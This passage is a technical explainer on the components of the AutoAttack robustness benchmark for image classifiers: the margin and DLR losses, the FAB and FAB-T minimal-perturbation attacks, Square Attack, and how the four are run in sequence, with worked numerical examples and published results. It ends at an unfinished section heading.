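The CW loss, max_{j≠y} zⱼ − z_y, is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. It is positive when the model is wrong and negative when it is right, so if the allowed set contains an adversarial example, the maximum of the loss is positive (or zero for a tie). Its gradient is ∇zⱼ − ∇z_y, where j is the highest wrong class. The coefficients are always 1 and −1, and the loss has no exponentials that could underflow.

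Many papers call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. It comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which compared seven objectives for finding the smallest change that leads to a chosen wrong class and ranked CE last. That ranking doesn't carry over directly to PGD, because the 2016 attack minimised a weighted sum of the objective and the size of the change, and PGD has no such weight. No fixed weight suited CE, whose gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example.

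*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) uses the margin loss to remedy a failure of CE in APGD. The paper reports that APGD with CE could not reduce one model to 0% accuracy, even after extensive tuning and with an l∞ bound of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image entirely. It calls the loss it used instead a modified DLR loss, but that loss has no denominator and is therefore the margin loss.

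The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them by a constant normally does no harm, since it changes neither the sign of the gradient nor the order of the loss values that APGD compares at its checkpoints. Croce and Hein note that an extreme constant could still mask the gradient. A factor that varies from image to image can cause problems at much less extreme values. Suppose a model multiplies its logits by a positive number s(x). Its decisions stay the same, but as long as the image is classified correctly, an attack can raise the margin loss towards zero by moving to where s(x) is small, without narrowing the gap between the correct class and any wrong class in the unscaled logits.

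### The difference of logits ratio

DLR removes this dependence by dividing the margin by another gap. With z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ … for the logits in decreasing order:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The denominator has to be a difference of logits so that adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the loss. Multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change it either, because the constant cancels in the ratio. The denominator subtracts the third-highest logit, z₍₃₎, from the highest, z₍₁₎, because z₍₃₎ is the highest logit that gives a useful gradient. With z₍₂₎ instead, the denominator would equal the numerator on every correctly classified image, so the loss would always be −1 there and its gradient zero.

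On a correctly classified image, DLR ranges from −1, when the second and third logits are tied, to 0, when the first and second are tied. The attack can therefore raise DLR by moving the second logit closer to the first and further from the third. DLR is positive when the image is misclassified. It is undefined when the top three logits are equal, and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) sets it to 0 in that case.

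If a four-class model outputs logits 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, DLR = −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. The table gives the losses and the two main coefficients of the CE gradient, as they would be computed in single precision, for these logits and for the same logits multiplied by 10 and 100.

| Logits | CE | CE coefficient, correct class | CE coefficient, runner-up | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
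| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.149 | −0.138 | 0.117 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −20 | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −200 | −0.5 |

In the last row the CE gradient has vanished, but DLR still gives the attack a direction to follow. At the original logits, raising the runner-up by a small amount δ adds δ/4 to DLR, and lowering either the first or the third logit by δ adds δ/8. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes these rates 100 times smaller, but the logits also change 100 times faster with the image, so the gradient of DLR with respect to the pixels stays the same.

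### The targeted version

A targeted attack pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t. Croce and Hein adapt the loss as follows:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The new denominator is needed when t is in third place. The old one would again equal the numerator, and the loss would be stuck at −1. Averaging the third and fourth logits prevents this. In the example, the denominator is 5 − (1 + 0)/2 = 4.5, so the loss is −2/4.5 ≈ −0.44 if the target is the runner-up, −4/4.5 ≈ −0.89 for the third class and −5/4.5 ≈ −1.11 for the fourth. Multiplying all the logits by 100 also leaves these values unchanged.

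DLR needs at least three classes, and targeted DLR at least four. Changing the denominator cannot extend DLR to two classes, because a loss that is unaffected by shifting and rescaling two logits can depend only on which one is larger. Such a loss is constant on each side of the decision boundary, so its gradient there is zero. For two-class problems, evaluators have to use a different loss, such as the margin.

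### How the three losses compare

On average over the 43 deterministic l∞ models, APGD was strongest with untargeted DLR, about a percentage point weaker with the margin loss, and much weaker with CE, but the results varied widely between models. The next table shows the lowest robust accuracy that any of the seven attacks (six versions of PGD, and APGD) reached with each loss on four of the CIFAR-10 models.

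| Model | CE | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral adversarial training, second model | 61.0% | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 62.5% | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 78.9% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled data | 59.9% | 61.1% | 62.0% |

By this measure, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Croce and Hein conclude that DLR is more stable. With APGD alone, the difference on the first model in the table is larger, at 63.8% against 36.6%.

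DLR's lead over the margin loss in the average comes from a few defenses that probably mask their gradients. DLR beat the margin loss by more than a point on only five models, the same five CIFAR-10 models on which plain PGD with a step of 2ε had outperformed APGD. On most of the others, the margin loss was slightly better, usually by less than a point. DLR is worth including in an attack that has to run unattended on unknown models, but an evaluator with an ordinary adversarially trained model would gain nothing by using untargeted DLR instead of the margin loss.

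CE was the best of the three losses on several such models, including the last one in the table, so it fails only occasionally, but severely. Under the l2 norm, the best results for the three losses were within a point of each other on all six models.

Yu and colleagues object that the margin loss and DLR both ignore most of the logits, which may weaken the attack. Other researchers have instead changed the margin, for example by computing it from probabilities rather than logits (the probability margin loss).

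### Why cross-entropy stays, and where DLR fails

Croce and Hein kept CE partly because it is widely used and partly because it works best on randomized models, whose output for the same image varies from run to run. An adversarial example just past the decision boundary may fail on the next run. Maximising CE keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the first error, which makes the error more likely to recur. Maximising untargeted DLR also pushes the example past the boundary, but when the correct class falls to third place, the loss is exactly 1 and its gradient is zero.

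In all nine tests on randomized defenses, APGD with CE measured lower robust accuracy than APGD with untargeted DLR, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. This is weaker evidence than nine independent tests would be, because six of them used three variants of a single model at two bounds, and Croce and Hein made the adversarial examples on one variant and reused them on the other two.

Neither loss helps when the logits have no useful gradient. A discontinuous classifier's logits can jump between neighbouring images, so the gradient at one image is little help in predicting the logits a short distance away. Against one such defense, k-winners-take-all, APGD left robust accuracy above 30% with either loss, while an attack that uses no gradients lowered it to about 20%.

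## FAB, the attack that looks for the smallest change

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), the third attack in AutoAttack, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's decision. It does not maximise a loss or search within a fixed bound. Croce and Hein (2019) presented it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, the year before AutoAttack.

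### Minimising the size of the change

Let y be the correct class of an image x, and write hⱼ(z) = gⱼ(z) − g_y(z) for the gap between the logit of a wrong class j and the correct logit at an image z. The classifier is wrong at z as soon as any of these gaps rises above zero. FAB tries to solve

minimise ‖z − x‖ over all valid images z with hⱼ(z) ≥ 0 for at least one j ≠ y

Finding the exact size of the smallest adversarial change is NP-hard for realistic networks, so FAB returns an upper bound on it. If FAB finds an adversarial example at distance 0.02, the image is not robust at any ε of 0.02 or more. With one such distance per test image, an evaluator can plot the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, whereas PGD needs a new run for each value of ε.

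AutoAttack uses only one point of that curve. Croce's code counts a FAB result as a success only if the change is no larger than ε, so an adversarial example slightly further away counts as a failure. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object to evaluations at a single ε because the curves of two models can cross. They ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack under the l2 norm, and 17 moved by at least five places when ε changed.

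### One iteration

FAB builds on DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an attack designed to find small perturbations quickly. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, moves the image to where the decision boundary would then be, and repeats this until the classifier makes a mistake. It has no mechanism for staying close to the original image. FAB keeps the linear approximation and adds a bias towards the original.

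Starting from x₀ = x, each iteration goes through five steps.

1. **Linearise.** For each wrong class j, approximate the boundary between j and the correct class by the hyperplane of points z with hⱼ(xₖ) + ⟨∇hⱼ(xₖ), z − xₖ⟩ = 0. The distance from xₖ to this hyperplane is |hⱼ(xₖ)| / ‖∇hⱼ(xₖ)‖\*. For an l∞ attack, ‖·‖\* is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and for l2 it is their Euclidean length. Choose the class with the nearest hyperplane.
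2. **Project.** Find the point on that hyperplane closest to xₖ among those with all pixel values between 0 and 1. Call the move to it dₖ. Do the same from the original image x and call that move d.
3. **Mix.** Compute the weight λ = min( ‖dₖ‖ / (‖dₖ‖ + ‖d‖), 0.1 ).
4. **Overshoot.** Make both moves 5% too long, combine them, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1:

   xₖ₊₁ = clip( (1 − λ) · (xₖ + 1.05 · dₖ) + λ · (x + 1.05 · d) )

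5. **Step back.** If the classifier gets xₖ₊₁ wrong, store it if it is the closest adversarial example so far. Then replace it with x + 0.9 · (xₖ₊₁ − x), which is a tenth closer to the original.

The weight λ reflects how much to trust the linear approximation, which is accurate only near xₖ. When xₖ is close to the boundary, λ is small and the attack stays near it. When xₖ is further away, the projection from the original image gets more weight, up to 0.1. The overshoot helps the attack cross a boundary that curves away from the hyperplane. After the attack succeeds, the step back usually leaves the image near the boundary, and the next iteration crosses it again at a point that may be closer to x.

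The three constants are α_max = 0.1, η = 1.05 and β = 0.9 in the paper's notation, where α and η have different meanings than in APGD. The original experiments used 100 iterations for nearly all tests. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with far fewer classes, they used α_max = 0.05 and η = 1.3 instead. AutoAttack uses 100 iterations and the first set of constants for every data set. FAB has no step size to choose, because the distance to the hyperplane determines the length of each move.

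After the iterations, the original version runs a short final search along the line between x and the best adversarial example. It uses linear interpolation to estimate where the decision changes, and repeats this three times. Croce's code for AutoAttack omits this search. Optional restarts begin at a random point whose distance from x is half that of the best adversarial example so far. Before the first success, FAB sets this distance to half of ε, and the original code by Croce and Hein uses ε for nothing else.

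### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, both 0.5, and a single wrong class with the gap h(z) = 3z₁ + 4z₂ − 4.2. At the image, h = −0.7, so the classifier is right. The gradient of h is (3, 4).

Under the l∞ norm, the distance to the boundary is 0.7 / (3 + 4) = 0.1. Both values may move by the full distance, so the nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.6). Under l2, the distance is 0.7 / √(3² + 4²) = 0.14. The values move in proportion to the gradient, by 0.084 and 0.112, so the nearest boundary point is (0.584, 0.612).

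The pixel limits matter when a value is close to 0 or 1. If the image is moved to (0.5, 0.95) and the constant is changed from 4.2 to 6, the gap is again −0.7. The second value can now rise by only 0.05, so the first has to rise enough to close the rest of the gap.

| Image | Norm | Nearest valid boundary point | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | l∞ | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | l2 | (0.584, 0.612) | 0.14 |
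| (0.5, 0.95) | l∞ | (0.667, 1) | 0.167 |
| (0.5, 0.95) | l2 | (0.667, 1) | 0.174 |

DeepFool ignores the pixel limits when it projects, then clips the result. For the second image under l∞, it would move to (0.6, 1.05), clip to (0.6, 1), and fall short of the boundary, with a gap of −0.2. FAB's exact projection takes little more computation than sorting the pixel values. If no valid image lies on the hyperplane, FAB moves to the corner of the pixel range closest to the hyperplane.

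The first image also shows how the full iteration behaves under l∞. Both values change equally, so one number describes the perturbation. The first iteration overshoots to 0.105, which is an adversarial example, and then steps back to 0.0945. The boundary is now only 0.0055 away, so overshooting by 5% of that distance adds much less. With λ ≈ 0.05, the second iteration reaches about 0.1005, close to the smallest possible change of 0.1. Later iterations do no better, and the final search would remove the remaining 0.0005.

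### Rescaled logits and masked gradients

Croce and Hein prove that FAB's output stays the same when all the logits are rescaled or shifted by a constant. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes every gap and every gradient 100 times as large, so both sides of the hyperplane equation grow by the same factor and the hyperplane doesn't move. Adding a constant to all the logits leaves the gaps unchanged. FAB also avoids the exponentials that make the gradient of cross-entropy round to zero.

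Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a new loss but without adversarial training, at an l∞ bound of ε = 8/255. The network's designers had reported 31.4% robust accuracy. PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million let the same attack reduce accuracy to 12.9% with a step size of ε/10 and to 2.5% with ε/2. FAB reduced it to 0.3% on the original logits, with no tuning.

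A factor s(x) that varies from image to image is harder to handle, because it adds a term h · ∇s to the gradient of the gap. But this term shrinks to zero at the decision boundary, where h = 0, and FAB spends most of its iterations near the boundary. Working near the boundary may also explain some of FAB's success on other masked models, because once it has found any misclassified image, however distant, it can work inwards from the boundary and no longer depends on the gradients close to x.

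On an MNIST network adversarially trained for l∞, FAB with 100 restarts reduced robust accuracy to 0.2% under the l2 norm at ε = 2, compared with 57.8% for PGD with 100 restarts. A single run of FAB reduced it to 15.6%. Under l∞, the norm used in training, FAB did worse than PGD at large bounds. At ε = 0.35, with 100 restarts each, FAB reduced robust accuracy to 23.8% and PGD reduced it to 13.8%.

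FAB can suffer from gradient masking because it depends on the length of the gradient as well as its direction. The direction determines how the hyperplane is tilted, and the length relative to the gap between logits determines how far away it is. If a model flattens its logits around an image without narrowing the gaps between them, FAB will place the boundary much too far away. The original paper's conclusion that FAB does not suffer from gradient masking, because only the direction of the gradient matters, is therefore too strong.

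### The number of classes and FAB-T

To find the nearest hyperplane, FAB needs the gradient of every logit with respect to every pixel value. These gradients form the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per class. For a CIFAR-10 image, it has 10 × 3,072 entries, about 31,000. For an ImageNet image at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels, it has 1,000 × 150,528 entries, about 150 million, which take up 600 megabytes in single precision. FAB would have to compute this matrix for each image at every iteration.

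The targeted version, FAB-T, fixes one wrong class t in advance and uses only the hyperplane between t and the correct class. It therefore needs only the gradient of g_t − g_y, however many classes there are. The target guides the search, but misclassification into any wrong class counts as success.

AutoAttack runs FAB-T for 100 iterations against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits at the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. Each run starts from the original image. Once a run finds an adversarial example within ε, the code skips the remaining targets for that image. This saves time, but FAB-T in AutoAttack therefore does not always search all the targets for the smallest change.

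Fixing the target usually made the attack stronger, too. In the AutoAttack paper, Croce and Hein compared FAB-T with untargeted FAB, run with five restarts, on 32 CIFAR-10 models. Robust accuracy was lower under FAB-T on 29 of them, mostly by half a percentage point or less. The gap was larger, 1.4 to 3.5 points, on the five models where PGD had worked best with a step size of 2ε. Some of FAB-T's advantage may come from running nine times instead of five.

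On MNIST, FAB-T was worse on eight of nine models, by 0.5 to 2.3 points. Its lack of random starts is a plausible reason. In the original FAB experiments, using 100 restarts instead of one run lowered robust accuracy from 91.2% to 88.5% on the l∞-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3. The same increase changed robust accuracy by half a point on the corresponding CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255.

### FAB against the attacks of its time

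In the original experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein used three networks per data set: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training for l∞ and one with adversarial training for l2. For each norm, they measured the robust accuracy of all six networks at five bounds. The table gives the averages over these 30 cases for FAB, PGD and the minimal-norm attacks then in use. SparseFool is a variant of DeepFool for the l1 norm, the Linear Region Attack exploits the piecewise linear structure of many networks, and EAD adapts Carlini and Wagner's attack to l1.

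| Attack | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 58.8% | 56.1% | – |
| SparseFool | – | – | 64.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | – | 45.1% | – |
| Linear Region Attack | – | 37.0% | – |
| EAD | – | – | 35.8% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 46.1% | 44.9% | 49.5% |
| FAB, 10 restarts | 46.2% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 45.5% | 35.6% | 29.5% |

The l∞-trained MNIST network accounts for much of FAB's lead under l2 and l1. Excluding that network, FAB with 100 restarts averages 39.6% under l2, compared with 40.9% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 32.1% under l1, compared with 32.6% for EAD. On Restricted ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB under l∞ and l2, but weaker under l1.

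FAB was also faster than PGD at testing all five bounds. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 restarts, FAB took 12,093 seconds and PGD took 31,900. But PGD needed a separate run for each bound, at about 6,400 seconds per run. AutoAttack tests only one bound, and for that PGD took about half as long as a full run of FAB.

Newer minimal-norm attacks have overtaken FAB. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each the same number of passes through the network, and scored them by how close their perturbations came to the smallest found by any attack. FAB was not in the top five for any norm on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. This budget put FAB at some disadvantage, because its code computes the gradients of the two logits in separate backward passes where one would do. The 2026 evaluation by Scionis and colleagues used seven minimal-norm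 attacks, including a version of APGD but not FAB. Whether FAB is still worth including in AutoAttack depends on what it adds to the other three attacks.

### Where FAB fails

FAB is a poor test of randomized models because it keeps only the smallest adversarial example it finds, which lies on the decision boundary or just beyond it. Examples further past the boundary are more likely to survive the model's random variation, but FAB discards them. On three variants of a randomized CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255, robust accuracy was between 63% and 66% under FAB and between 7% and 12% under APGD with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein therefore leave FAB out when they run AutoAttack on randomized defenses.

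FAB also fails on models without usable gradients. Neither FAB nor FAB-T found any adversarial examples within the bound against k-winners-take-all, the discontinuous defense that also hindered APGD. Both left robust accuracy at 79.28%, the model's accuracy on unaltered images.

FAB-T also failed, for less clear reasons, on the CIFAR-10 defense that regularises the network's Jacobian. It left 58.13% robust accuracy, while APGD with the targeted DLR loss left 0.53%, so the gradients must point in useful directions. FAB-T may have failed because FAB also relies on the gradients' length to estimate the distance to the boundary, whereas APGD under l∞ uses only their signs.

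## Square Attack, the attack that uses no gradients

Square Attack, the fourth attack in AutoAttack, changes a random square patch of the image, runs the model on the result, and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to a mistake. Maksym Andriushchenko, Nicolas Flammarion, Croce and Hein designed it in 2019 as a black-box attack, for attackers who can see a model's scores but not its parameters. An evaluator who runs AutoAttack also has the parameters, and uses Square Attack to find models whose misleading gradients weaken the other three attacks.

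### Random search

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes two common ways to attack a model through its scores. One is to estimate the gradient from many queries, and the other is random search, which Square Attack uses. Let x be the original image, δₖ the current change and L the margin loss. Each iteration modifies δₖ at random to get a proposal δ′, queries the model once, and applies the rule

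δₖ₊₁ = δ′ if L(x + δ′) > L(x + δₖ), otherwise δₖ₊₁ = δₖ

The loss therefore never falls. Each query takes one forward pass and no backward pass. Since the rule uses only loss values, it works equally well if the gradient is zero, points the wrong way or doesn't exist. But the loss has to vary between proposals. If a model returned only the most likely class, every proposal that wasn't an adversarial example would have the same loss, so the loss couldn't guide the search.

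### The l∞ version, step by step

1. **Start with stripes.** Divide the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel, add either ε or −ε, chosen at random.
2. **Place a square.** Take the side length s from a schedule and pick a random position at which the square fits inside the image.
3. **Choose its colour.** Draw one random sign per channel, which gives eight possible colours for an RGB image. Add 2ε or −2ε to every value of that channel inside the square.
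4. **Clip.** Return every value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1.
5. **Query and decide.** Keep the new image if its margin loss is higher. Stop if the model misclassifies it, and otherwise go back to step 2.

The 2ε in step 3 ensures that, after clipping, each channel has the same change throughout the square, except at pixels so dark or bright that the limits 0 and 1 interfere. A value at −ε moves to +ε, while one already at +ε moves to 3ε and clipping brings it back to +ε.

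The torchattacks library contains a port of AutoAttack's code for this attack. The port draws positions from a range that is one too short, so no square reaches the bottom row or the right-hand column. On a CIFAR-10 image, 63 of the 1,024 pixels therefore keep their starting stripes. The code also accepts any proposal that the model misclassifies, whatever its loss. This matters only with the optional cross-entropy loss, which can fall even when the model misclassifies the proposal.

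### Why squares, and why the edge of the allowed set

If the loss were linear in the pixel values, the best change to each value would be +ε or −ε, depending on the sign of its slope. Networks are not linear, but Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) note in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* that the strongest perturbations usually lie on the boundary of the allowed set. Square Attack therefore never tries intermediate values.

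The square shape suits convolutional networks. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of its input, often 3 × 3 pixels, and applies the same weights at every position. If an attacker may change 100 pixels, a 10 × 10 square completely fills 64 such windows, a 4 × 25 rectangle fills 46, and 100 scattered pixels fill none. In a filled window, the changes to each channel all have the same sign, so their effects add up if the weights mostly agree in sign. If the weights cancel, as in a filter that detects edges, the layer responds only along the square's border. The argument is a heuristic, and other shapes can work. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) uses areas derived from the image itself.

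The eight colours are not equally useful. Yatsura and colleagues trained a small network to choose colours during the attack based on which had recently succeeded. Against one CIFAR-10 model, it picked black and white, the two colours that move all three channels in the same direction, about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% under uniform sampling.

### The schedule for the size of the squares

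The schedule sets p, the share of the image's pixels that a square covers. On an image w pixels wide and high, the square's side is w · √p, rounded to a whole pixel. AutoAttack starts with p = 0.8, so the first squares on a 32 × 32 image are 29 pixels wide (32 · √0.8 ≈ 28.6). The published schedule halves p after 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the query budget. The torchattacks code also halves it after 5%. The table gives the sides for a budget of 10,000 queries.

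| Queries | p, published schedule | Side, published schedule | Side, torchattacks code |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 0.8 | 29 | 29 |
| 11–50 | 0.4 | 20 | 20 |
| 51–200 | 0.2 | 14 | 14 |
| 201–500 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 501–1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 7 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 0.05 | 7 | 5 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 0.025 | 5 | 4 |
| 4,001–6,000 | 0.0125 | 4 | 3 |
| 6,001–8,000 | 0.00625 | 3 | 2 |
| 8,001–10,000 | 0.003125 | 2 | 1 |

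Like APGD's step size schedule, the search moves from coarse changes to fine ones. But AutoAttack gives Square Attack a single run of only 5,000 queries, and Croce and Hein did not compress the square-size schedule to fit that limit. The run ends while the squares are still 4 pixels wide, or 3 with the extra halving. Torchattacks compresses the schedule by default, so its default Square Attack differs from AutoAttack's.

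Yatsura and colleagues compared AutoAttack's schedule, which stops halfway, with the original, which is compressed to fit the query budget and by default starts at p = 0.3 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack's schedule was weaker on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, leaving robust accuracy 2.8 and 1.2 points higher after 5,000 queries. On two ImageNet models it did slightly better than the original, but the difference was too small for the experiment to measure reliably. The schedules also started at different sizes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of stopping early.

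### The l2 version

The l2 norm limits the total length of the change to ε, so a larger change in one place requires a smaller one elsewhere. The attack starts with a 5 × 5 grid of tiles, each 6 pixels wide on a CIFAR-10 image. Each tile contains a pattern with a positive half and a negative half, both strongest at their centres and weaker towards their edges. The attack draws the sign of the pattern at random for each channel and scales the whole change to length ε.

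Each iteration then picks two square windows of equal size. It erases the change in one window and transfers the length of that change to the other, along with any length left unused by earlier clipping. In the receiving window, it blends a new pattern with the existing change. It then rescales the whole change to length ε, clips the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, and applies the same acceptance rule as before. The window size follows the same schedule, except that the side is always an odd number of pixels and at least 3.

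### How many queries it needs

In late 2019, the designers of Square Attack reported that it needed 2 to 7 times fewer queries on average than the best previous l∞ attack on several ImageNet networks, with a higher success rate. In the 2020 conference version of their paper, they gave a smaller factor, 1.8 to 3. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still describes the attack as very powerful and as needing only a few dozen queries.

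Yatsura and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet network, a ResNet-50, at an l∞ bound of 0.05. Its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 8.8% within 500 queries and to 0.2% within 2,500. Making the model predict one chosen wrong class was much harder, and the attack still failed on 34.4% of the images after 5,000 queries.

Adversarially trained models need far more queries. The next table gives the robust accuracy of one such CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 83.3%, and the full AutoAttack ensemble reduces it to 43.2%. In the last row, small trained networks choose the size and colour of each square as the attack proceeds.

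| Version of Square Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | 69.7% | 63.5% | 55.1% | 50.8% |
| AutoAttack's schedule | 69.5% | 63.9% | 57.4% | 53.6% |
| Learned choices | 63.9% | 59.1% | 53.0% | 49.8% |

Over 16 robust CIFAR-10 models, the learned version beat the better of the two fixed schedules by an average of 4.3 points at 500 queries, but by only 0.4 points at 5,000. Fixed schedules therefore waste queries mainly when few are allowed. They shrink the squares even when proposals are succeeding, whereas the learned version then keeps them large for longer.

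### A check on gradient masking

Square Attack should do worse than APGD, and when it does better, masked gradients are a likely reason. AutoAttack can flag these cases automatically. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) particularly welcome adaptive attacks on the flagged models.

In the 2020 evaluation, Square Attack reduced robust accuracy further than APGD with cross-entropy on 7 of the 31 CIFAR-10 models designed for l∞ robustness. APGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced it even further on 6 of those 7, all except k-winners-take-all, the discontinuous defense.

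| CIFAR-10 defense | Unaltered images | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 48.0% |
| New loss, no adversarial training | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.5% | 56.6% | 35.9% | 61.3% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 71.4% |

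For k-winners-take-all, even the accuracy measured with Square Attack was much too high. When Croce and Hein reran the attack with 10,000 queries and 10 restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%.

If Square Attack beats a gradient-based attack, that is good evidence of misleading gradients, but this check can miss them. In the fourth row, the cross-entropy attack overstated the model's robustness by more than 20 points, and Square Attack overstated it by even more, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem.

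On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on eight of the nine models, by 0.6 to 5.6 points, and on the ninth it tied with targeted APGD at 0% robust accuracy. Adding the other three attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.16 points more. One likely reason is that the bound of ε = 0.3 lets a pixel value move across a large part of its range, so the gradient at one image gives little information about the rest of the allowed set.

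### Where it is weak

On most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, Square Attack is far weaker than the gradient attacks. It typically left robust accuracy 6 to 10 points higher than targeted APGD did under l∞, and 10 to 12 points higher under l2. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network at 4/255, robust accuracy was 46.8% under Square Attack and 27.7% under targeted APGD. An informative gradient gives a direction for every pixel value at once, while a Square Attack query only determines whether to keep or discard one square. *RobustBlack* (Djilani and Ghamizi, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet and found that even the most advanced also struggled against simple adversarially trained models.

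Randomized models interfere with the acceptance rule. The attack may keep a useless square because random variation in the model's output improved its loss, then reject better squares because their losses look worse by comparison. Random Logit Scaling, a defense against attacks of this kind, multiplies the logits by a random positive factor, so margins from different queries aren't comparable. In principle, an attacker could respond by using the DLR loss, which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled.

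Croce and Hein adapted Square Attack to randomized models by averaging the loss over 20 forward passes per proposal, and cut the iterations to 1,000 to limit computation. Against one randomized ensemble of networks, Square Attack lowered accuracy only from 82.4% to 78.6%, while APGD with cross-entropy lowered it to 48.8%.

Noise doesn't explain all of Square Attack's poor results on these defenses. One of the randomized classifiers varied so little between runs that Croce and Hein attacked it as if it were deterministic, yet Square Attack still left it with 73.1% robust accuracy, while APGD with cross-entropy left it with 7.2%. Randomness also doesn't always protect a model from Square Attack, since its designers used it in 2019 to break a recently proposed randomized defense.

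## How the four attacks are combined

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in a fixed order and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. Croce and Hein fixed the number of runs, the budget of each run and the internal settings of the attacks, so the standard version is the same for every model and data set.

| Attack, in order | Runs per image | Budget per run | Passes for a surviving image |
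|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 100 iterations | 200 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations | 1,800 |
| FAB-T | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |
| Total | 20 | | 9,700 |

The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest logits at the original image. The last column gives the approximate number of forward and backward passes through the network for an image on which all four attacks fail. An APGD iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, and a Square Attack query takes one forward pass. Melis, Scionis and colleagues published counts in *Less Is More?* that imply about three passes per FAB-T iteration.

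### Ten images through the sequence

An image counts as non-robust once any attack finds an adversarial example for it, so AutoAttack runs each later attack only on the images for which every earlier attack failed. Within the targeted attacks, it likewise skips an image's remaining target classes after the first success. This assumes that the model's output for one image doesn't depend on which other images are in the batch.

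Suppose that an evaluator tests a model on ten images, and that the model gets image 1 wrong without any attack.

| Stage | Images attacked | Images defeated | Robust accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | – | 1 | 90% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 2–10 | 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 5–10 | 5 (first target), 6 (fourth target) | 40% |
| FAB-T | 7–10 | 7 (second target) | 30% |
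| Square Attack | 8–10 | 8 (after 1,200 queries) | 20% |

Each attack would leave a much higher robust accuracy if it were run separately on all the images. If targeted APGD also defeats images 2 and 3, FAB-T images 2 and 5, and Square Attack image 2, the four attacks alone leave robust accuracies of 60%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The ensemble reaches 20% because the attacks succeed on different images.

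In practice, combining the attacks usually gains far less. On 41 of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein evaluated, the best single attack came within half a percentage point of the ensemble, and the largest gap was 2.2 points. The ensemble is more useful as protection against relying on the wrong attack. Targeted APGD was the most dependable of the four, but it still trailed the best attack by 12 points on one model. On their worst models, FAB-T trailed by 59 points, Square Attack by 70 and APGD with cross-entropy by 89.

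Because the attacks run in sequence, FAB-T only runs on images that APGD has already failed on, so a small drop in robust accuracy at the FAB-T stage of the program's log doesn't show that FAB-T is weak. To compare the attacks, the user has to choose the option that runs each one on the whole test set.

### What an evaluation costs

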